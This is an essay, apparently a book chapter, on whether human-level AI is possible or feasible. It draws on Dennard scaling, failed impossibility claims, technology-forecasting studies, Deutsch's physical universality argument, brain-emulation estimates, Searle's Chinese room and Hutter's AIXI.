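Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM supplied part of such a theory for computer chips in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of κ and lower its voltage by the same factor, the electric charge has less far to go, so the transistor can switch κ times as often. Its power consumption is proportional to its capacitance times its voltage squared times its switching rate. Capacitance falls by a factor of κ, voltage squared falls by κ², and the switching rate rises by κ, so each transistor's power falls by κ². But κ² times as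 many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gets no hotter. With κ at 1.4, each generation of chips had twice the transistors and ran 40% faster on the same power.

These rules do well on several of the five tests. They gave engineers instructions in volts and nanometres, and anyone could check the result. But they did not cover how to print smaller transistors or whether customers would keep paying for the factories, and Moore's trend depended on both.

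This scaling stopped when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which it turns on. Dennard and his colleagues had pointed out that this property doesn't scale with the rest. By the mid-2000s the leakage was too large to ignore, and designers had to hold the voltage near one volt. With a fixed voltage in the same formula, the power per transistor no longer falls, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. Clock speeds had risen more than thirtyfold in the ten years to 2004, to nearly 4 gigahertz, and they have not doubled since. Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on one chip.

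In 2004, a graph of clock speeds alone gave no reason to expect that they would stop rising. Someone who understood Dennard's rules could have named the assumption to watch, but not the year it would fail.

### Barriers that people found late

Inventors were drawing wheels meant to turn for ever by the twelfth century. In a typical design, hinged weights swing outwards on one side of the wheel, where they have more leverage, and fold inwards on the other. But more of the weights are then on the folded side, and the two effects cancel. People tried hundreds of variations. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining such designs, but physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s. For some seven centuries, then, no one could prove that perpetual motion was impossible.

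Well before that, a long history of failed attempts had convinced good scientists that perpetual motion was impossible. Carnot's 1824 argument takes this as a premise. If some engine were more efficient than his ideal one between the same two temperatures, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat to the boiler and still have work left over, which would be perpetual motion.

David Hilbert's decision problem took much less time to settle. In 1928, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement in a basic system of logic is valid. The early signs were good, because logicians already had such procedures for several restricted classes of statement. The mathematician G. H. Hardy felt sure that no general procedure existed, but he couldn't prove it.

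In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that Hilbert's procedure cannot exist. Turing first defined a mechanical procedure precisely by describing a simple imaginary computer. The rest of the argument, as it is now taught, starts by assuming that a program H could determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Then another program, D, could read the text of any program, use H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and do the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, so H cannot exist. Turing also showed how to turn questions of this kind about a machine into statements of logic. Hilbert's procedure would answer those questions too, so it cannot exist either.

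In 1936, Church and Turing independently proved that no general procedure can solve Hilbert's decision problem. Eight years earlier, an optimist could have correctly pointed to steady progress on special cases and the absence of any known barrier. Nobody could have recognised the barrier before Turing and Church defined what a procedure was.

### Denials that failed

Scientists have also confidently described barriers that didn't exist. In September 1901, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a machine able to carry even one man through the air would require "some new metal or some new force".

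His main reason was geometric. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper digest of another article he wrote two years later, gives the example of an inventor who makes a flyer small enough to fit in a matchbox and able to carry a button. When he builds another twice as large in every direction, it can carry two or three buttons but never four.

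If the small machine weighs 1 and carries a load of L, a copy n times as large in each dimension can lift n²(1 + L) in total but weighs n³, so it can't lift itself once n is greater than 1 + L. If the button weighs three times as much as the small machine, a machine twice the size carries about 2.7 buttons, and one four times the size carries none.

All of this is correct if the speed stays the same. But lift also grows with the square of the speed, so a machine twice as large can support eight times the weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. That requires a more powerful engine, and petrol engines were improving quickly. Newcomb also assumed that a wing must get its stiffness from its material. He wanted a metal sheet twenty metres square, more than eight times the Flyer's wing area, and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. The Wrights used cloth over a wooden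 frame and stiffened it by bracing two wings against each other with wires.

In the article that the newspaper summarized, published on 22 October 1903, Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had eventually proved impossible. The Wrights flew eight weeks later. People often quote him as calling flight "utterly impossible", but Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* could find no source for that. His 1901 and 1903 articles were more guarded, and in the later one he said that past experience did not make his conclusion necessary. His 1906 essay collection is harder to defend. In it he claimed to have shown, as completely as possible, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances by air. The Wrights had flown 24 miles the previous year. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded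 readers of that claim in 1911, after a pilot had crossed a third of the continent.

Ernest Rutherford made a similar mistake in September 1933, when he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Few people knew the subject better. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei with fast protons, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts. But only very roughly one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, and accelerating each proton took up to half a million electronvolts, so the energy released was less than a millionth of the energy put in.

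Rutherford was right about that method and every other in which the experimenter has to supply the energy for each reaction separately. Szilard thought of the chain reaction that same month. It avoids this requirement because each reaction sets off the next. Fermi's team had one running in Chicago by December 1942.

A claim that something cannot be done has to cover every way of doing it, so its premises must be at least as well tested as those of a theory showing that it can be done. The conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, including those nobody has thought of. Newcomb's geometry ruled out only enlarged copies of one design at one speed, and Rutherford's arithmetic ruled out only one way of getting energy by splitting atoms.

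### How well do trends forecast?

Stories like these can't give us a success rate, because people remember the sceptics who were wrong about aeroplanes and forget those who were right about something else. Newcomb describes one forgotten case, in which Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd, but no one has made it work.

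A fairer method is to forecast the progress of many technologies using only the data available at some past date, then compare the forecasts with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, each with between 10 and 39 years of data on price and production. It tested six formulas, including a generalised form of Moore's law and Wright's law. Under the generalised Moore's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, the cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles.

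Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. The two laws agree closely because production also tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, each law implies the other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law is badly wrong about a technology, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

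Errors grow with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured them on a logarithmic scale, on which a forecast of double the true value is as wrong as a forecast of half, and found that the square root of the error rises by about 0.025 for each additional year of the forecast. Using data ending in 2009, they expected household solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, within a factor of two (3 to 12 cents), and 2 cents in 2030, within a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents).

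Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors ought to grow. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a steady trend plus a random shock each year, and the shocks never wear off. If the forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

((m − 1) / (m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

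in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, squared. The τ inside the bracket comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend, a mistake that every extra year repeats. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the usual fluctuation from the same few years.

With m at 5, the typical error is about 1.5 yearly fluctuations after one year, 7.7 after ten and 14 after twenty. Using 16 years of data lowers the ten-year error to 4.3. Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they adjusted the model for this, it matched the errors well. At horizons beyond about eleven years, progress was slightly slower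 than the trends implied, though few of the series are long enough to test that.

This result is impressive for a method that uses no knowledge of how the technologies work. The method also lets forecasters estimate the odds that a trend will continue. The price of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

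The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, though. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They judged improvement over each technology's whole history, so the selection used data that a forecaster at the time could not have had. They might therefore have removed a technology that improved for a while and then got worse. Their results changed little when they randomly removed half of the remaining technologies, but this doesn't test for bias in the original selection. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find that ran for ten years without a gap, which tends to exclude products that failed early.

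A larger limitation is that both studies track the cost of existing products. The price history of solar panels begins after the first panel was made, and fusion electricity has no price history because nobody has ever sold any. The studies are good evidence that an existing product will keep getting cheaper, but they don't show when somebody will manage to do something for the first time.

Forecasts of that sort have a worse reputation and have had much less systematic testing. Newcomb remarked that someone in 1801 imagining the coming century would probably have included flying machines but not railways or the telegraph. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had predicted breakthroughs poorly, probably because it expected new products to come straight out of new science. The study suggests watching for components that are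 improving fast, such as computer chips, and asking what they will soon make affordable. That is sensible advice, but it only works if one knows how good the component has to be, as the Wrights knew roughly how light an engine they needed.

### Alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won a prize at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, for an influential older paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi, who worked at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced 2017). He meant that researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone understood.

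In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's complaint about the lack of theory in machine learning insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers have almost always made the device before anyone had the theory, citing the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He compared the complaint to criticising Watt for not being Carnot. He added that the demand for theory had done real damage, because researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years. The networks worked, but nobody could guarantee that training would converge.

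Some of his examples support his point better than others. Dutch spectacle makers had telescopes in 1608, three years before Johannes Kepler published an account of how two lenses form the image, and the steam engine is nearly as good an example. The airplane is a weaker one, because the Wrights had tested figures for lift. Radio came before information theory, as he wrote, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his equations in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in 1887 to test the prediction. Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, twelve years before an electronic one first ran a program from its own memory.

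The good examples show that it is a mistake to abandon a working device because nobody can explain it, and the neglect of neural networks supports the same point. But in each case the builders already had a machine that did the job, if badly, so the examples give no reason to expect a capability that no one has demonstrated. They also include only things that worked, and leave out failures such as perpetual motion wheels.

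In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important, and he did not claim that machine learning would fail. He said that the problem wasn't really one of theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what the experts knew intuitively. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* reports that at a later conference he and several colleagues proposed removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which mattered. Watt did much the same kind of work when he investigated where the steam went.

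A comparison with cryptography supports his worry. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's comment on the exchange, likens code-making before Shannon, and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's work in the 1970s, to alchemy. For centuries people devised ciphers by ingenuity and trial and error, and many seemed to work. But without a theory of what makes a cipher secure, they could not tell a strong cipher from one that nobody had broken yet.

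The alchemists are an awkward example for both men. They discovered phosphorus and several acids, and greatly improved distillation, so their methods did produce results. But they never made gold out of another metal. Physicists did so in 1941, when they turned mercury into gold with a particle accelerator, but this requires changing the atom's nucleus, which no chemical reaction does. The alchemists' discoveries therefore brought them no closer to making gold, and they had no theory from which they could have learned this.

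Whether machine learning is more like steam power or alchemy depends on what we want from it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that neural networks are still trained with methods found largely by trial and error. They believe a theory is emerging that will predict how networks learn and how well they perform, but they don't claim that it already shows what a network would need to match a person.

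## Do the laws of physics already imply that a machine can match a person?

Deutsch's argument that AGI must be possible is the closest thing optimists have to a derivation. Its premises are that the brain is a finite physical system and that a universal computer can simulate any such system as accurately as one likes. Together they imply that some program would make a computer respond to every situation as a particular person would, and therefore perform at a human level.

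The argument doesn't require a definition of intelligence, because an accurate enough simulation of the brain would reproduce whatever the brain does to produce intelligent behaviour. Both premises need support, and even if they hold, they show only that such a program exists.

### A machine that can imitate any other

The simple imaginary computer that Turing used in 1936 has a paper tape divided into squares. It reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. To add 1 to a binary number, for example, it starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing each 1 to a 0. When it reaches a 0, it changes that to a 1 and stops. This turns 1011 into 1100, or eleven into twelve.

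A table of rules is a finite piece of text, so it can go on a tape like any other data. Turing showed how to design one machine, the universal machine, that reads another machine's table from its tape and then does whatever the other machine would have done. Apart from its limited memory, a phone is a universal machine, which is why it can run programs its manufacturer never thought of.

Turing proved that the universal machine can imitate every other Turing machine. He could not prove that Turing machines can do everything people would call a calculation, because that idea is informal. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following rules with pencil and paper. Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, calls the original justifications for it rather ad hoc. Turing went through the kinds of step a mathematician might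 take and argued that his machine could copy each one. Logicians have since proposed many other definitions of calculation, and the standard ones are all equivalent to his. This is good evidence for the thesis, though it isn't a proof.

The thesis concerns people who are following rules, so it doesn't cover whatever a brain does when someone thinks of a joke. It also leaves open whether some physical process does things that no Turing machine can imitate, so an argument about brains needs a further claim about what such processes can do.

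### From calculation to matter

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed the principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could really exist. "Perfectly" means that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system. The computer must also work by finite means, so only a finite part of it may change at each step, and its rules must have a finite description.

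Turing's machine does not meet this standard in classical physics. A classical particle can be anywhere along a continuous line, and a finite tape cannot exactly describe most of those positions. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. He showed that it can approximate, as closely as one likes, any change that quantum theory allows in a group of qubits, by combining ordinary operations with eight extra ones on single qubits.

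The remaining gap can be closed because every real system exchanges some heat with its surroundings, which makes its behaviour noisy. Deutsch showed that this noisy behaviour is equivalent to a random mixture of processes that the computer can carry out exactly, and the computer can generate the randomness itself. It can therefore perfectly simulate any real system with a finite number of distinguishable states. An ordinary computer could calculate the same probabilities to any accuracy, but usually far more slowly.

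Deutsch wrote that whether nature satisfies his principle must remain open until physicists better understand the states and dynamics of the universe. He compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation can refute because the law doesn't specify how to measure energy. Physicists test such principles indirectly, by checking whether the theories that survive experiments obey them. About two decades later, Nielsen knew of no seriously proposed theory that was known to break Deutsch's principle, but he thought nobody had settled whether general relativity or the standard model of particle physics obeys it.

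| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One Turing machine can imitate all the others | Theorem |
| Turing machines can follow any procedure a person could follow by rule | Thesis that nearly everyone accepts |
| A universal quantum computer can simulate any real quantum system with finitely many distinguishable states | Theorem |
| Every finite physical system has finitely many distinguishable states | Conjecture with theoretical support |
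| The brain is such a system and obeys quantum theory | Inference from well-tested physics and the conjecture above |

In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch said that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. This is a stronger claim than his 1985 result, which showed that quantum theory is compatible with universality. The difference probably matters little for brains, because the open questions in physics mostly concern very high energies and very strong gravity, while the brain's chemistry depends on some of the best-tested physics.

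### How finite is a brain?

Deutsch's evidence that a physical system has finitely many states came from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. If a small box could hold unlimited entropy, someone could lower it into a black hole and reduce the total entropy of the universe, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. Bekenstein concluded that a system with energy E, inside a sphere of radius R, can hold at most

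2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light.

The encyclopedia article *Bekenstein bound* applies the bound to a brain with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a volume of 1,260 cubic centimetres. A sphere of that volume has a radius of 6.7 centimetres, and the brain's energy, from E = mc², is 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules. With these values, the formula shows that a complete description of the brain needs at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

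The bound is less secure than this arithmetic. *The Bekenstein Bound* (Page, 2018) lists counterexamples for many ways of defining a system's energy, size and entropy. In 2008 the physicist Horacio Casini found definitions for which he could prove the bound. One of Page's own counterexamples works only when 2πRE/ħc is below about 0.0001. For a brain this quantity is about 10⁴², so I doubt that exceptions of this sort affect the argument.

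At one bit per atom, storing 2.6 × 10⁴² bits would take a cube of silicon 37 kilometres across, and that would record the brain at only one instant. An ordinary computer that followed every quantum possibility would need far more memory, because in general it would have to keep a separate number for each distinguishable state, and there could be 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10⁴² of them. Both memories are finite, but nobody will ever build either.

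Bekenstein's bound is so large because it counts every state that a brain's energy could take in a brain's volume, and hardly any of those states are brains. A brain is mostly water, and the measured entropy of 1.5 kilograms of water is about 6 × 10²⁶ bits. Even that is thousands of times the capacity of all the world's data storage.

Estimates based on the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, are much smaller. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle reports counts of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an assumption that each stores a few bits. At four bits each, 10¹⁵ synapses would store 500 terabytes, which a couple of dozen hard drives can hold.

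Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate the computing speed needed. The first models the signals between neurons. If there are 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. At 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The other three methods scale up from artificial systems that do the work of a small part of the brain, calculate the maximum computation that physics allows on the brain's 20 watts, and consider how much information the brain's parts exchange.

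In a summary published by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. In *Brain limits*, Merkle used the energy a nerve needs to send a signal one millimetre to calculate that a ten-watt brain could send at most 2 × 10¹⁵ such signals per second. The similarity between the two figures is a little misleading, because Merkle counted signals rather than arithmetic operations. Still, a single Nvidia H100 chip, on sale since 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second.

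There are two arguments, one from fundamental physics and one from neurons. The first has strong premises but requires a computer that nobody could build. Companies already own the kind of computer the second requires, but the second assumes that nearly all the molecular detail in a brain is irrelevant to what the brain can do, and universality doesn't imply this. Carlsmith doesn't try to prove the first argument and starts by assuming that a powerful enough computer could in principle do any cognitive task a brain can.

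### Copying a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of the second argument in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be an AI. He concluded that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a catastrophe or a deliberate ban prevents it. An emulation here is a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and "before long" means within centuries.

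The doubtful premise is that people will be able to simulate a brain. They would need a map of its wiring, measurements of what each connection does, and a computer fast enough to run the simulation.

Biologists published the wiring of a small worm, *C. elegans*, in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, but four decades later researchers still lacked a model that reproduces everything it does. The wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, or how chemicals that spread between neurons change the neurons' behaviour.

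Results for the fruit fly are more encouraging. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Researchers used it to build a simulation that treated every neuron as the same very simple device. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. This is some evidence that much of the molecular detail can be left out, at least for simple behaviour, though the model reproduces only a few reflexes and is far from simulating a whole fly.

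By the end of 2025, measuring the brain looked like a bigger obstacle to emulating it than computing power. In April, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contained about 500 million synapses and took up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, so imaging it in the same detail would produce about two zettabytes of data. Later that year, American and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, roughly the scale of a whole mouse cortex. Nobody had mapped those synapses in a real mouse, so the team generated them from statistics.

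### Repeating evolution

Chalmers also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) argues that the evolution of intelligence on Earth, the one planet we have been able to study closely, is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Suppose that intelligent life arises on one habitable planet in ten, or on only one in 10²⁰. In a large enough universe, it will arise somewhere in either case, and everyone who asks the question will find that it arose on their own planet. Observing this therefore gives us little reason to prefer one figure to the other. Some philosophers disagree because they think we should favour theories on which more observers exist, which would support the idea that intelligence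 evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom did not think that dispute was settled.

They found better evidence in other animals. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and their ancestors split from ours long before any of the three lineages had a large brain. Even if octopuses were stupid, we would still be here to ask the question, so their cleverness is less subject to this bias. It suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck. It doesn't show how likely the last step was, from clever animals to people, which as far as we know happened only once.

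Even if evolution needed no luck, repeating it would take a huge amount of computation. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical time performed about 10²⁵ operations per second. Over about a billion years, that comes to roughly 10⁴¹ operations. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a range that works out at about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times that. At the best efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, 10⁴¹ operations would use about a hundred million years of the world's current energy consumption.

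This doesn't refute Chalmers, because he never proposed to copy evolution's method. Most of those operations went to insects and worms, and natural selection favoured intelligence only where it helped animals reproduce. Engineers can aim at intelligence directly. They also train neural networks by calculating which way to adjust each number, which is much more efficient than making random changes and keeping the good ones. But 10⁴¹ operations would have to be reduced enormously to become practical, and nobody has worked out how large a reduction to expect.

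Deutsch raises another difficulty in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He notes that people invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years, so the benefits of innovation can't have driven the evolution of the human brain. He thinks it evolved because understanding helped people copy complicated skills from their elders. If he is right, someone who reran evolution and rewarded innovation would be selecting for a different ability than evolution did. He also thinks the experiment, if it worked, would be the most immoral in history because of the suffering involved.

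He is more optimistic about how much remains to be discovered. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he argues that because humans have general intelligence and apes do not, the information for achieving it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Those differences include about 35 million single letters, which would take up less than 10 megabytes. But they work by modifying an ape, so a list of them would be useful only to someone who could already build an ape, and no one knows how to do that.

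### Objections to the physical argument

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) directly criticize the argument from physics. They also have their own case that AGI is impossible, but these criticisms don't depend on it. They call themselves strict materialists and don't think there is anything supernatural about the mind.

They object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that physics has good models only of artificial or highly idealised systems. They are right that it is a conjecture, as Deutsch himself said in 1985. But the argument requires only that brains be computable, not every physical system. Rejecting it would mean supposing, as Roger Penrose does, that brains use some physics that no computer can imitate. Deutsch reports that most researchers in quantum computation find this implausible.

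A materialist would also have trouble denying that some manufactured object could match a person, even if no computer could. All electrons are identical, as are all protons and all neutrons, so the laws of physics would apply to a duplicate brain assembled in a factory, with a body to keep it alive, just as they apply to the original. The brain therefore shows that about 1.5 kilograms of ordinary matter can produce human-level intelligence on 20 watts, but not that silicon can.

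Landgrebe and Smith's next objection is more damaging. They say that even if a computer could simulate the brain from its equations and starting state, nobody can obtain either. The brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. The objection is surely right about simulating a particular brain particle by particle, and the Bekenstein figure supports the same conclusion.

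The argument is weaker against less detailed emulations. Heat constantly jostles every molecule in a brain, and people remain themselves through fevers and the steady loss of neurons, so their abilities can't depend on the exact position of each particle. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that the system has to work as a whole, and they cite the effect of psychoactive drugs. Drugs do show that some of the chemistry matters, but a drug acts on enormous numbers of similar molecules at once, and a model could represent its effect as a change in a few averages. It is unclear whether anyone can find all the averages that matter, and the worm with 302 neurons is a reason for caution.

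Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world, and would not be a model that predicts that world. This seems to me irrelevant to whether a machine can match a person, because a person also follows only one path and can't predict the world very well. They say that intelligence is responding adequately to new situations without preparation, as the human brain does. An exact simulation connected to the same senses would respond in the same way.

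The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese symbols. The man follows the rules and sends out answers that a native speaker would accept, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle compared simulated understanding to a simulated fire, which nobody expects to burn anything down, and concluded that running a program isn't sufficient for understanding, however well the program performs.

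Deutsch makes a similar point about technology in *Physics, Philosophy and Quantum Technology*. He concludes that the theory of computation can't settle what people can build, because that depends on resources such as atoms and energy. The theory treats a working fusion reactor as just another state of matter that a universal computer could simulate, and it would treat some perpetual motion machines the same way.

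For intellectual work, though, a simulation is often as good as the original. A simulated chess player wins real games and a simulated accountant would produce real accounts, whereas a simulated reactor cannot heat homes. Searle's man in the room gives the right answers, which is all that the performance definition of human-level intelligence requires. If Searle is right, such a machine might have no mind, which would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it but would not affect whether it could do the work.

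Searle has also argued that the mind only seems like a program because people always compare it to their latest technology, as earlier generations did with steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replies that universality is a consequence of physics, not a metaphor. This answers Searle on whether a computer could imitate a brain. It doesn't show that the brain is organised like a program, but the argument from physics doesn't depend on that.

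### What the argument delivers

The argument from physics does better on the five tests than one might expect. It derives a clear target, behaving as a person would. Most of its premises about the brain are well tested, though the limit on the number of states is not. It gives sufficient conditions: the brain's complete starting state, the laws that govern it, suitable inputs and a large enough computer. Physicists can estimate how much memory this takes. The argument could also be refuted if someone discovered that neurons use a process no computer can imitate.

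The argument from physics lacks a set of conditions that could be met in practice. Replacing 10⁴² bits with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second makes the hardware cheap, but adds the condition of having the right software, which has no unit of measurement. Shannon's proof didn't supply a practical code either, but it showed that a code picked at random would almost certainly be good, whereas a program picked at random would almost certainly do nothing useful. Universality doesn't show how to find the rare exceptions. The argument is a strong case that AGI is physically possible, but it does little to establish whether AGI is feasible.

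This is why Deutsch can be certain that AGI is possible and still dismiss the efforts to build it. In their summary of his talk, Deutsch and Siskin claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. His example is chess programs, which have improved because programmers kept narrowing the search to moves that serve a fixed goal. A person can decide to play for an interesting position instead of a win, or refuse to play. He therefore expects that anyone trying to create an AGI will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

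That conclusion comes from his theory of knowledge, which he takes largely from the philosopher Karl Popper, and someone can accept the physics without accepting the theory. Evolution is an awkward case for him because it selected our ancestors by how many descendants they left, a standard none of them chose, and still produced people who can refuse to play chess.

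## Is there a mathematical theory of general intelligence?

The argument from physics doesn't show how to find a program as intelligent as a person. Some researchers instead define the best possible intelligent agent mathematically, then ask how close a real computer could come to it. The best-known such theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It builds on a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

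### Predicting a sequence

If a device prints 010101, most people would guess that the next digit is 0, although countless rules that fit these digits would print a 1 next.

Solomonoff justified the guess by considering every computer program whose output starts with the observed digits. He gave each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that the next digit is 0 is the total weight of the matching programs that print 0 next, divided by the total weight of all the matching programs.

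If "repeat 01 for ever" takes 10 bits and "print 010101, then only 1s" takes 16, the first program gets 2⁶, or 64, times as much weight as the second. If these were the only two candidates, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 64/65, or about 98%. The method is a precise version of Occam's razor that keeps every explanation that fits but gives shorter ones more weight.

It also learns quickly. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derives a simple bound on its errors. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the whole sequence, and let p be the probability that the method gave, at each step, to the digit that actually came next. Then, over the whole infinite sequence,

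Σ (1 − p)² ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K

For K = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 347. The sum grows by at least 0.25 each time the method gives the true digit a probability of a half or less, so this can happen at most 1,386 times, however long the sequence is. A similar bound holds for sequences that are partly random, as long as a computer could calculate the probabilities.

The length of a program depends on the universal reference machine, much as the length of a text depends on the language. This hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a constant to K.

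However, no computer can carry out the method exactly. Finding all the programs that fit requires knowing which programs will ever print another digit, and Turing's work on whether programs stop shows that no general procedure can determine this. Running the programs for longer reveals more of those that fit, but one never knows when the list is complete.

### From prediction to action

AIXI adds actions to Solomonoff's method. (The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter xi, Hutter's symbol for the weighting.) The agent collects reward from its environment in turns, as in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and Hutter treats the environment as an unknown program q. A plan p is a complete rule for responding to whatever happens. On each turn, AIXI takes the first action of the plan that maximises

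Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

The sum covers every program q that fits everything the agent has seen so far, and V(p, q) is the reward that plan p would collect from q between now and the end of the agent's lifetime. AIXI calculates how each plan would do in every world that fits the evidence, averages the results with more weight on simple worlds, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average. After the next observation, it drops the programs that no longer fit and repeats the calculation.

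A toy example has two levers and only three candidate worlds.

| World | Program length | Share of the weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 4/7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 2/7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/7 | 0.5 | 0, and then neither lever ever pays again |

With n rounds left, always pulling left earns n/2. If the agent tries the right lever, it loses one round's reward and goes back to the left lever in world A, earns 1 in every round in world B, and earns nothing in world C. The weighted average is (4n − 2)/7. The two choices are equal with four rounds left. With three left, pulling left is better (1.5 against about 1.4), and with ten left, trying the right lever is better (about 5.4 against 5). Hutter did not have to add a rule about when to experiment, because the formula already accounts for both what the agent might learn and what it might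 lose.

Hutter's proven results about AIXI are much weaker than the results on prediction. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may never learn about actions it doesn't take, and some mistakes are permanent. In one possible world, pulling the left lever first leads to full reward forever and pulling the right lever first leads to none. In another, the levers are swapped. No agent can do well in both worlds, so no theorem can guarantee success everywhere. Hutter therefore presents AIXI's universal optimality as something he expects, not as a theorem.

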